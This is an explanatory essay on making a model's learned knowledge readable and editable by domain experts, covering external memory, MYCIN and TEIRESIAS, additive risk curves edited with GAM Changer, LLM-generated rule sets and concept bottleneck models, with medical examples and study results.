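# Learned knowledge that both people and models can read and edit

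## What a shared store of learned knowledge would have to be

In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following instructions written by a programmer. Such a program, called a model, can tell diseased leaves from healthy ones or answer a question about medicines, but nobody has written down the knowledge behind its answers, which is stored in a very large set of numbers. Many people therefore call these systems opaque, or "black boxes". Beisbart (2026) notes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* that even computer scientists struggle to explain why a model gives a certain output for a given input.

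Opacity is a particular problem for people who know a subject well and want a model to know it too. A domain expert, such as a doctor or a plant scientist, usually teaches a model indirectly, by labeling examples or rating answers, and training has to infer what the expert meant. The expert cannot then open the model and check the inference. A shared store would solve this by holding learned knowledge in one object that experts read and edit and that the model itself uses when it answers. Even an accurate description kept alongside the model would not qualify, because the model would not use it.

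### Where a model's knowledge sits

Most current models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple computing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes, over billions or trillions of examples (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so nobody repeats it to fix one error. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. For each new input, the network computes a set of intermediate numbers, called activations, to produce its answer. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) gives a slightly simplified rule that a language model holds what it got from training in its weights and what it got from the current input in its activations.

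The present input is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Developers measure it in tokens, or word fragments. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists 512 tokens for the original 2017 transformer, the design behind today's language models, and 10 million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout in 2025. Anyone can read and change the text in the window. But in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that a long context is expensive, that models use its parts unevenly, and that its contents are lost when the session ends.

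*AI Meets Brain* (2025) adds a third location for knowledge, besides the weights and the context window. This is an external store of files or a database outside the network, and a search step copies relevant passages from it into the context. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, compare external records with knowledge held in weights and activations. People can add, revise, merge and delete external records, and can log each record's provenance (where it came from and who changed it). Internal knowledge is harder to locate and gives the weakest support for auditing and deletion. However, the usefulness of an external store depends on what someone wrote into it and what the search finds.

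### How a doctor's correction reaches a model

Suppose a doctor asks a language model whether a patient on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, can take the antibiotic clarithromycin, and the model wrongly answers that the combination is safe. Clarithromycin blocks an enzyme that clears simvastatin from the body, and the build-up can destroy muscle. The doctor knows that the combination is unsafe and why, and that the same reasoning applies to other drugs that strongly block this enzyme.

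Errors of this general kind occur. Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, gave the medication lists of 101 intensive-care patients to the September 2025 version of ChatGPT-5 and compared the results with UpToDate, a rule-based checker. Of the model's 726 alerts, 349 were for drug pairs for which UpToDate lists no interaction. The model also missed 25 interactions that UpToDate rates as major. UpToDate is not definitive, and models have improved a good deal since. But however good a model is, its weights cannot contain a guideline that appeared after its training ended, and *Deep learning and generative AI for medical imaging and clinical decision support* reports failures on such guidelines.

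The doctor's most familiar option is to label this pair of drugs "avoid combination". Developers can gather many such labels and train the model further on them, which is called fine-tuning. Because the label doesn't include the reason for the verdict, the model has to learn from many other labelled pairs how far the verdict extends. These labels also take a lot of expert work. For *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 750 cases, and three board-certified pharmacists independently reviewed each one. That makes 2,250 expert reviews, before any discussion of disagreements, for a set the researchers call small by the standards of language models.

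A preference rating conveys even less. The doctor picks the better of two answers, and training rewards the model for producing answers like the preferred one (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The choice conveys at most one bit of information. It does not show whether the doctor preferred the answer for its pharmacology or its cautious tone, and if both answers call the drug pair safe, the doctor has no way to object. Ratings are quick to give and suit qualities that are hard to define, but they are poorly suited to conveying a specific fact, such as how an enzyme works.

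Some researchers have let experts correct the model's reasons as well as its answers. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked for a mark on every part of an input that ought not to matter, and added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = -\sum_{n,k} y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

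The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the right answer to example $n$ and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives it. In the middle term, $A_{nd}$ is 1 where the expert has marked part $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant, and the derivative measures how much the prediction would shift if that part changed. The last term keeps the weights $\theta$ small, and the two $\lambda$ values set how much each penalty counts. If the expert marks nothing, the formula reduces to the one for ordinary training.

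Ross and colleagues tried this on images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. The shade of the patch revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. After the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the same network reaches on clean digits. The researchers knew exactly where to put the marks because they had added the patches themselves.

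In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) found a network relying on a false clue that they had not planted in the data. The network told diseased sugar beet leaves from healthy ones with 99% accuracy on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph. Maps of the image regions behind each decision showed that it was relying on the gel underneath the leaf samples. Experts marked the gel as irrelevant, and after retraining, accuracy fell to 95%. The loss was worthwhile because the retrained network did better when the background changed. When the researchers replaced the background of the test images with average values from whole training images, the original network's accuracy dropped to 50%, no better than chance, while the retrained network scored 82%. When they used averages from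 the background alone, the original scored 81% and the retrained network 87%.

The doctor could do the equivalent by finding that the model's answer relied on the patient's age and marking age as irrelevant. This removes a bad reason but doesn't supply the good one. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink the influence of irrelevant inputs because they could not know in advance how large the influence of relevant ones should be. Marking also takes labour. In a toy problem with coloured squares, they needed about 1,000 marked examples, or 50 if every training batch included marked ones. They concede that marking is hard when the individual parts of an input, such as single pixels, mean little on their own. The correction ends up in the weights, as any label does, so the doctor has to judge from later answers and explanations whether it worked.

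The remaining option is direct editing. An engineer can change the weights to reverse the answer about this one pair. *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gives a practical reason for working on weights, since the original training data may be gone by the time a network needs repair. But the doctor cannot do this unaided, and Gao and colleagues list side effects among the known problems with updating knowledge in weights. If the system consults an external store, the doctor can instead open the entry on simvastatin and add the verdict, the enzyme and the wider class of drugs. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes such memories as attractive because people can edit them and the model adapts without expensive retraining. The doctor can then pass on everything they know about the case. However, the old error stays in the weights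 and may return whenever the search step misses the new entry.

### The Advice Taker

Researchers have wanted to improve programs by telling them things since the early days of artificial intelligence. John McCarthy presented a proposal for an "advice taker" at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) describes a program that would hold its knowledge as sentences in a formal logical language and draw the immediate consequences of anything new. A person could then improve its behaviour by making statements to it, while knowing little or nothing about how it worked internally. In a progress report for an MIT laboratory, McCarthy and Minsky called it a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences.

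A shared store has to accept what people tell it and also learn from experience. McCarthy held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can be capable of learning it. He also objected that a small change in behaviour, easy to express at a high level of abstraction, has no simple counterpart in a neural network, then called a nerve net. That objection still applies. The doctor's correction takes one sentence in English, but in the weights it takes an unknown set of scattered adjustments. McCarthy put off learning from experience until telling worked, and the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, whose rules people largely wrote by hand, did not combine the two either.

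### Four conditions

An entry in a store is *learned* if training, or the model itself, produced it at least in part from data or experience, even if a person has since corrected it. A rulebook written entirely by people does not qualify.

An entry is *readable* if a domain expert with no background in machine learning can understand it and use it to predict what the model will do in cases where the model draws on it. A plausible entry can fail this test, since a paragraph about simvastatin can be fluent and medically correct while the model reaches its answers some other way. Ross and colleagues similarly reserve the word "explanation" for reliable information about the rules a model has implicitly adopted. Wrong entries give the clearest evidence of readability, because an expert can predict a model's right answers from medical knowledge alone. An expert who reads a mistaken entry and then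 correctly predicts the model's mistakes has learned from the entry how the model behaves.

An entry is *editable* if the expert can pick it out, replace it with content they choose, leave the other entries alone, and restore the old version later. Every neural network can be retrained, but that does not make it editable. The expert supplies more examples and the algorithm determines which weights move, so only testing reveals what has changed. To undo the change, engineers must go back to a saved copy of the weights and lose whatever the model has learned since. An external store may not be editable even if engineers can update it without retraining. Gao and colleagues observe that some such stores hold only long strings of numbers, which nobody can read.

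An entry is *used* if the model's answers depend on it. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides notation that makes this precise. Let $M$ be everything in the store, $o$ what the model currently observes and $Q$ the task. A retrieval step $R$ selects content, $m = R(M, o, Q)$, and the model then acts according to $a = \pi(o, m, Q)$. An entry can go unused at either step: $R$ may never select it, or $\pi$ may give the same answer with or without it because the weights already favour that answer. Deleting the entry and asking again will usually reveal either failure. Han and colleagues apply a stricter test to memory systems, which is whether their contents improve later behaviour or are merely recalled. Use as defined here requires only dependence, so an entry that makes the answers worse still counts as used.

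Two of these conditions cover how the machine writes to and reads from the store, and two cover how the expert does. Gao and colleagues list six advantages of explicit knowledge, including that people can inspect it, edit it and trace its source, but none of the six requires a model to act on it. That omission matters for several things that people might take for a shared store.

### Cases that come close

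An encyclopedia that a model searches is readable and editable, and the model uses it whenever the search finds the right page. Han and colleagues recount that the original retrieval-augmented system searched Wikipedia in this way. But the encyclopedia doesn't count as learned knowledge here, because people wrote it and its pages would be the same if the model had never existed. If the model added entries drawn from its own cases, those entries would count as learned.

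Many recent models write out intermediate steps in plain language, a "chain of thought", before they answer. A doctor may well spot the false claim about clarithromycin among these steps. Yet the chain doesn't meet the *readable* requirement, because a model's stated reasons may not reflect what drives its behaviour, as Gao and colleagues warn. It also falls short of the *editable* requirement. The doctor can strike out the false step for one patient, but the correction doesn't carry over to the new chain the model writes for the next.

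A researcher might label a single unit in a network "statins" because it responds to text about cholesterol drugs. The unit is learned, and the model uses it. The label fails the requirement that the model use it, because the researcher could change it to "antibiotics" without changing any of the model's answers.

A model's published documentation fails the same condition, and it isn't *learned* either, because the model's developers wrote it to describe the model from outside. A doctor who reads there that the model is weak on drug interactions has good reason to double-check its answers, but correcting the document would not change those answers.

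A program that the model wrote comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Suppose the model has studied a hospital's records, written a short script that flags dangerous drug pairs, and now runs it for every new prescription. The script is learned, the model uses it, and a changed line takes effect exactly as written. But a doctor who does not write code may be unable to tell which line holds a mistake, and Gao and colleagues rate programs as only moderately open to inspection, below text, tables and rules. If the script keeps its drug pairs in a plain table, the doctor can find the row for simvastatin and clarithromycin and correct it. That table meets all four conditions, even though the code around it does not.

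## Rules and risk curves that experts correct by hand

In the 1970s, doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. Its medical knowledge was held as several hundred if-then rules, separate from the code that applied them. This store was much like that table of drug pairs, except that the team wrote all of it themselves. Rule 184, for example, gives a certainty of 0.3 that an organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* if it is rod-shaped, stains gram-negative, grows with or without oxygen and has no known category. MYCIN worked backwards from each question, looking for rules that could answer it and then trying to establish their conditions, often with the help of further rules.

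Hand-written rules could perform well. In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) had eight specialists judge prescriptions for ten meningitis cases without knowing who had written them. MYCIN, a program whose rules were written by hand, received an acceptability rating of 65%, higher than any of the nine people it was compared with.

### How an expert corrected MYCIN

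A companion program, TEIRESIAS, helped experts who could not program to find and repair faults in the rules. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, prints a full session. MYCIN had attributed a patient's blood infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert objected that *Pseudomonas* did not belong there and that two other bacteria, a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus*, were missing. The repair took six steps:

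1. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, the source of the *Pseudomonas* conclusion. The expert judged the rule correct but said that its condition about the unknown category should have failed. The organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria.
2. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have established this category and marked the condition on which each had failed. The expert found both correct and agreed that neither fitted this patient, so a rule had to be missing.
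3. The expert typed the missing rule in English. If the patient has a primary bacteraemia (a bloodstream infection with no known source) and the culture comes from a normally sterile site, the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae, with a certainty of 0.8.
4. TEIRESIAS translated the rule into code and back into English. It had turned the two conditions into four, and the expert corrected them.
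5. TEIRESIAS compared the new rule with older ones on the same topic, most of which also mention where the organism entered the body. The expert accepted an extra condition, entry through the gut.
6. The expert typed a reason for the change, which TEIRESIAS filed with the rule's author, the date and the patient. MYCIN then reran the case.

All three errors disappeared. Once the category was known, Rule 184 no longer applied, and an older rule that needed the category supplied the two missing bacteria.

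Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, and the repair is logged under "Dr. Davis". The session therefore demonstrates the mechanism but is weak evidence of how an outside doctor would manage. According to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the MYCIN team, the infectious-disease specialists on the project never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely. MYCIN's rules were still readable, editable and used, though not learned, and TEIRESIAS could record their provenance.

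### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Researchers called the slow transfer of expertise into programs the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. The transfer usually went through a knowledge engineer. The expert told the engineer what to change, and the engineer changed the rules and reran old cases. The two then discussed what had gone wrong, and the expert tried new cases until the next fault appeared. The MYCIN team had hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others. But some experts needed to see similar rules before they could choose a certainty, and some needed to know how the program would combine that certainty with others. Some of what experts know may also be tacit, meaning they can act on it but can't state it.

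Rule sets also took work to maintain. Digital Equipment Corporation used the program XCON to configure computer systems. Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON grew to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year. That is roughly a dozen rules every working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and the company was writing a successor in a new rule language.

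In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project that tried to get past the bottleneck through sheer labour. Its staff wrote down common sense as statements in formal logic, hoping that a program with enough of them could learn the rest by reading. They entered millions of statements over the following decades. People trained in the notation can read and edit these statements, but most were written by hand rather than learned.

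A 1985 projection had expert-system sales growing elevenfold by 1990. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, found that this growth had not materialised, although companies had absorbed much of the technology into ordinary business software. Some rule systems worked as intended. At an Eli Lilly fermentation plant, one took over monitoring that had occupied a specialist for 40 hours a month.

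### Curves learned from patient records

A generalised additive model takes its content from data and keeps it in a form that people can read. Its formula is

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_k(x_k)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the inputs, such as a patient's age and temperature, and $y$ is the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the expected value $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$ is its probability, $p$. The number $b$ is a baseline, and training fits each function $f_i$ to the data. The link function $g$ changes the scale. For yes-or-no outcomes it is usually the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which lets the right-hand side take any value while the probability stays between 0 and 1.

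Each $f_i$ depends on one input, so a computer can plot it as a curve, for example with temperature on the horizontal axis and the contribution to risk on the vertical axis. A doctor could work out a prediction by hand by reading the height of each curve at the patient's values, adding the heights to the baseline and converting the total to a probability. A rise of 0.69 on any curve doubles the odds. These curves are the entire model, so redrawing one changes the predictions.

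In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues used such a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The model learned that asthma lowers the risk. In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), Wang, Kale and colleagues explain that patients with asthma probably did better because they received care earlier. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used the model to decide admissions could deny asthma patients the care that had kept them alive. Testing the model on other patients from the same records would not expose the problem, because the asthma patients among them had also received care earlier.

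Caruana and colleagues recount that a project in the 1990s found this pattern in a set of learned rules. That team decided against a more accurate neural network because it might contain similar patterns that nobody could see. In an additive model, the pattern is visible and easy to change. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its curve is a pair of bars. If the asthma bar were at −0.3, the model would multiply the odds of death by about 0.74. A doctor could set the bar to zero, or raise it above zero to reflect the danger. On the pneumonia data, the additive model predicted at least as well as opaque methods that combine many decision trees.

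### Redrawing a curve

Wang and colleagues built GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors make such changes without writing code. The doctor selects a stretch of a curve and can drag it up or down, draw a straight line across it, or level it to the value at either end. Another button replaces the stretch with the steadily rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to values that many patients share. In the pneumonia model, doctors can smooth the curve so that risk climbs gradually between the ages of 81 and 87.

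As the doctor edits, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those the edit affects, or for a subgroup such as women. It also lists what else the affected patients have in common, since an edit meant for the very old will mostly affect women. It saves each change with a timestamp and a note, and the doctor can undo any change.

A physician on the research team used GAM Changer on a model trained on the records of 26,564 children. The model predicted whether a child would receive treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its temperature curve was high at both ends, as medicine would suggest, but had three oddities:

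- Risk peaked near 96°F. The physician knew of no reason why 96°F should be more dangerous than 95°F, and drew a straight line across the peak.
- Risk dipped between 103 and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether fever medicine worked. The physician levelled the dip.
- Risk wavered between 104 and 105.5°F. The physician made the curve rise steadily.

The physician commented, "Taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer." The edits rest on that judgement, because the accuracy figures cannot show whether they were right. The model learned from treatment records, which reflect doctors' habits as well as children's illnesses, so a correct edit may lower its score on them. The network that judged sugar beet leaves by the gel beneath them also lost accuracy when experts corrected it.

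The user study involved seven data scientists from finance, healthcare and media. They found the tool easy to use and suited to their work, and the study found that adjusting models to satisfy regulators was already common. This evidence doesn't show how well a doctor could use the tool alone, because the participants were data scientists and the physicians who edited the medical models belonged to the research team.

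### Rudin's argument that opaque models are often unnecessary

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that readable models lose no accuracy in many high-stakes settings, which matters because a large loss would make them less valuable. She gives four premises for this argument in an interview with Scallan (2026), *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*.

She begins with noise. In lending, criminal justice and much of healthcare, people with the same recorded facts often end up with different outcomes. Noise of this kind makes it statistically harder to tell a simple model from a complex one, so many quite different models fit the data about equally well. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. If $L(f)$ is the error of model $f$, $f^*$ is the best model in the class $F$ under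 consideration, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, the set is

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Rudin's third premise is that a large set of good models will often contain a simple one. Her last is that people can find mistakes in a simple model and in its data. She learned this while working on New York's power grid, where an opaque model recommended repairs that made no sense. Engineers could troubleshoot the simple models that replaced it, which became more accurate than the opaque ones. Rudin, Chen and colleagues conclude in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models where possible, rather than on opaque models with explanations attached.

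Rudin and her collaborators have proved versions of the claim about noise. The third premise is weaker because it holds only "often". A large Rashomon set makes a simple model likely but does not guarantee one. Finding a simple model can also take time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets, and the methods that aimed for the sparsest models took significantly longer to train. Additive models built from small decision trees were among the best at predicting quantities. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also finds additive models competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but weaker when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among several inputs.

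The argument is hardest to apply to raw images and text. A doctor can judge a curve for temperature, but a curve for the brightness of one pixel means nothing, because the same pixel may show bone in one scan and background in the next. Rudin and colleagues reply that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult vision benchmarks. Such models generally still need a neural network to process the pixels. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, a network first turns the image into named properties, and an expert can read and edit only what comes after that step.

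### When two inputs carry the same information

The existence of many equally good models also makes any single one harder to interpret. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show how this affects curves. Suppose two inputs are so closely related that some function of the first, $h_1(x_1)$, nearly equals some function of the second, $h_2(x_2)$. Then for any number $\Delta$,

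$$f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) \approx \big[f_1(x_1) + \Delta h_1(x_1)\big] + \big[f_2(x_2) - \Delta h_2(x_2)\big]$$

Two models can have very different curves yet make almost the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues generated artificial data in which the outcome depended directly on three inputs, one of which was nearly the square of a fourth. A model given the correct three inputs had a test error of 0.528. A second model, given the fourth input instead of its near-square, had an error of 0.539, and repeated runs of either model varied by about 0.01. Someone shown only the second model would credit the effect to the wrong input.

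Because of this, an edit can look successful but fail. If the pneumonia records also listed inhaler prescriptions, which mostly go to people with asthma, training might attach the misleading protective effect to asthma, to inhalers or partly to each. A doctor who set the asthma bar to zero would remove only the part assigned to asthma, and the model could still underestimate the danger to asthma patients with inhaler prescriptions. If engineers later retrained the model without the asthma input, the inhaler bar could take on the whole effect. GAM Changer's list of shared characteristics could alert the doctor to the link, but the doctor would still have to find and correct the inhaler bar.

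Some training methods penalise curves that overlap in this way. The penalty does not determine which curve should include the effect, and if two inputs are identical, the choice between them is arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues would rather show experts several equally accurate models than one. The experts could then look for the model that best fits what they know about causes, though they would have more curves to check.

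### Rules that language models write from examples

Language models have eased the old bottleneck, because they can draft rules from labelled examples and leave experts to correct them. Many of these rules are code. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) describe a system called CLIPPER, which asks a language model for one short Python rule at a time. Each request includes a sample of examples, weighted towards those that the existing rules get wrong. The system then gives the new rule a weight

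$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p + \epsilon}{q + \epsilon}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the total weights of the positive and negative examples that the rule covers, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. To make a prediction, CLIPPER adds up a baseline and the weights of the rules that apply, much as an additive model adds up the heights of its curves. The language model plays no part at that stage.

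On seven tabular datasets with 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER made errors on 22.5% of test cases, compared with 23.4% for an older statistical rule-search method given equally small samples. The gap was wider on spam and sentiment tasks with 750 examples, where CLIPPER's error rate was 16.4% and the older method's was 26.0%. Part of the advantage came from the language model's prior knowledge. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names in the tables with meaningless codes, average error rose by 1.1 percentage points.

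In *RuleChef*, Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) tested whether people can correct such rules by commenting on them. The rules find personal details to remove from court decisions. One rule for quantities also matched case numbers such as 1432/03. The researchers explained the mistake in a sentence, and a language model rewrote the rule. The rule's F1 score, which combines the share of its matches that are right with the share of true cases it finds, rose from 5.7 to 35.6 out of 100. Comments on two other rules brought gains of 3.4 and 0.6 points, which are hard to distinguish from the variation of about 3 points between runs.

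RuleChef's rules did best on items with a fixed format, such as dates, and worse on names and places, which have to be recognised by meaning. On the full court decisions, 22 rules found 72% of the personal details, compared with 92% for a neural network trained on the task. The rules are search patterns made of brackets and symbols, so a lawyer would struggle to read them. The lawyer can criticise their results, but relies on the language model to turn that criticism into the right change.

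Rules in ordinary language remove that difficulty, but something must then decide whether a rule applies. *RLIE* (2025) uses a language model to decide, then combines its verdicts in a weighted sum. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a rulebook from scratch. The model drafts an exception when a rule applies to the wrong case, and a new rule when no rule covers a case and the default answer is wrong. A search then keeps the small set of rules that scores best on separate examples. One rule predicts that a hospital will readmit a cancer patient whom it discharged while the disease was unstable, with an exception for stable patients who have not started treatment. Each rule does not depend on the others, so an expert can edit it without rereading the rest.

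The researchers tested the rulebook on legal contracts, hospital readmissions and decisions on conference papers. Scores are macro-F1, the average F1 across the possible answers, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Language model without rules | With the rulebook | Smaller model tuned on labels alone | Smaller model after all training stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.743 | 0.790 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
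| Paper acceptance | 0.789 | 0.795 | 0.825 | 0.825 |
| Readmission | 0.517 | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.652 |

The rulebook helped on every task, and the version that consults it meets all four conditions for a shared store. The final column shows a smaller model that learned first from reasoning guided by the rulebook and then from practice. That model no longer reads the rules, so correcting one would not change its answers until engineers retrained it. The comparison somewhat overstates how much performance is lost by keeping the rules in use, because the rulebook came from a small part of the training data and the tuned models could draw on all of it.

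How well plain-language rules work also depends on the model that applies them. When Zhou and colleagues used a much smaller language model as the classifier, a rulebook lowered its score on two of the three tasks. Long Wang's *From Task Supervision to Natural-Language Rules through Global Explanation Spaces* (2026) extended the approach from classifying text to writing customer-service replies. The model succeeded in 29 of 30 conversations with seven learned rules and in 28 with a basic prompt, a difference too small to show a benefit.

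Rules can also come from a trained classifier. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extracted compact rules from tuned language models on six yes-or-no tasks. With 16 named variables, the rules reproduced 88.8% of the original models' decisions on average. If the original model still makes the decisions, the rules only describe it. The rules can also replace the model, with a small text reader supplying the variables. An expert's edits would then change decisions, but even before any edits, the rules would differ from the original model on about one decision in nine.

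## Named concepts between a model's input and its answer

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020. These models make each prediction in two steps, so that experts can correct predictions about images even though single pixels mean nothing to them. First, a neural network $g$ turns the input $x$ into values for a short list of named concepts, $c = g(x)$, such as the probability that a knee X-ray shows a bone spur. Then a much simpler model $f$ turns those values into an answer, $y = f(c)$. In the strict form of the design, $f$ receives only the concept values, so the image can affect the answer only through them.

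### Correcting one X-ray, or all of them

Suppose that $f$ estimates the probability $p$ of severe arthritis from three concepts (the numbers here are invented):

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -3 + 2.5\,c_{\text{spur}} + 2\,c_{\text{narrowing}} + 1\,c_{\text{hardening}}$$

For one patient, the network gives a probability of 0.1 that there is a bone spur, 0.9 that the joint space has narrowed and 0.2 that the bone has hardened. The right-hand side comes to −0.75, which makes the probability of severe arthritis 32%. A doctor looks at the X-ray, sees a spur that the network missed, and changes the 0.1 to 1. The right-hand side rises to 1.5 and the probability of severe arthritis rises to 82%.

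This corrects one case but leaves $g$ and $f$ unchanged, so the network may miss the same kind of spur in the next patient. To change every case, the doctor has to edit $f$. If narrowing counts for too much, perhaps because a badly positioned knee can look narrowed, the doctor can halve its weight from 2 to 1. This patient's probability then falls from 82% to 65%, and it also falls for everyone else whose X-ray shows narrowing. The edit works like moving the asthma bar in the pneumonia model, because $f$ is an additive model with concepts as inputs.

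In 2022, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues built on edits of this kind with the post-hoc concept bottleneck. They start from a trained network, locate named concepts in its activations and fit a new $f$ on top of them. In their user study, people edited $f$ through its concepts, and without retraining, the edited models did better on data that differed from the training data.

The doctor still cannot edit $g$, so if it keeps missing spurs, someone must correct the error on each X-ray or label more examples. The doctor also cannot mention a sign that isn't on the list. $f$ is the only part of the system that meets all four conditions for a shared store.

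### The cost of labelling concepts

To train $g$, people have to label the concepts as well as the answers. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built a model that uses six concepts, such as a striped chest, to tell two species of sparrow apart. Its $f$ needed only 51 labelled birds, while its $g$ needed 28,470 concept values, six for each of about 4,700 birds. In a similar model for spotting fraudulent emails, $g$ needed 6,384 concept values.

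Labels made with little effort can be wrong in ways that confuse readers. The sparrow pictures come from a widely used collection whose labels describe the species, not the photograph, so a bird seen from behind may be labeled "striped chest". Bogani and colleagues had to manually check the pictures they showed to people.

Label-free versions, which Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2023, remove most of this work. A language model proposes the concepts, and a model trained on captioned images scores how well each picture matches each phrase. This makes large concept lists practical, but the value for "bone spur" now reflects whatever the scoring model associates with those words. If that differs from what a radiologist means, the radiologist will misread every value under that name, and there are no human labels to check against.

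### When a concept carries more than its name

Even correct labels do not guarantee that a concept value contains only what its name suggests. The value is usually a probability, and a probability has room for extra information. Suppose, in another invented example, that the network has learned to give 0.9 to spurs in older patients and 0.8 to equally clear spurs in younger ones. A doctor would read both as "spur present". But if $f$ is

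$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -8.5 + 10\,c_{\text{spur}}$$

the older patient gets a probability of 62% and the younger one 38%. Age has affected the answer under the name of a bone spur. Researchers call this leakage.

Age may well help to predict arthritis, so leakage can raise accuracy, and a good test score doesn't rule it out. It causes problems when someone reads or corrects the concepts. A doctor reading the names would expect the same answer for both patients. A doctor who confirmed the younger patient's spur by setting the value to 1 would move the prediction from 38% to 82%, even though the doctor agreed with the network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender, so its name can mislead even someone who has calculated its exact effect on the answer.

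Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. They trained a network to predict just two concepts, whether a digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. Neither concept indicates whether any other digit is odd or even. But a model that received only the network's probabilities for the two concepts could classify the other digits as odd or even better than chance, because the probabilities also reflected the digits' shapes.

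One remedy is to train $f$ on people's concept labels instead of the network's outputs, so that it never learns to exploit the extra information. But then $f$ isn't trained on the network's mistakes, which it will receive as input in use. Another remedy is to round every value to yes or no. Our two patients would then get the same answer, but the network could no longer express doubt. Marton Havasi and colleagues argued in 2022 that leakage happens partly because the list of concepts is too short for the task, and they added a separate channel for what the list leaves out. The named concepts then have less need to carry extra information, but the model also uses a channel that has no name. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the natural remedies they tried did not fully prevent leakage.

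### Whether concepts help people decide

Bogani and colleagues used two of these remedies, yes-or-no concepts and separate training, in the models for their experiments. They recruited members of the public online and had 705 participants after exclusions. Each person classified either ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten birds as one of two sparrow species. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten. They randomly assigned people to work alone, to see the model's answer, to see its answer and its six concepts, or to see the concepts and be able to change them.

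| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

On emails, people with any of the three kinds of support did better than people working alone, but the differences among the three were too small to be reliable. When the model was wrong about an email, though, people who could see its concepts but not change them were right about 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. On sparrows, only the groups with concepts did reliably better than people working alone, and they did not reliably beat the group that saw only the answer.

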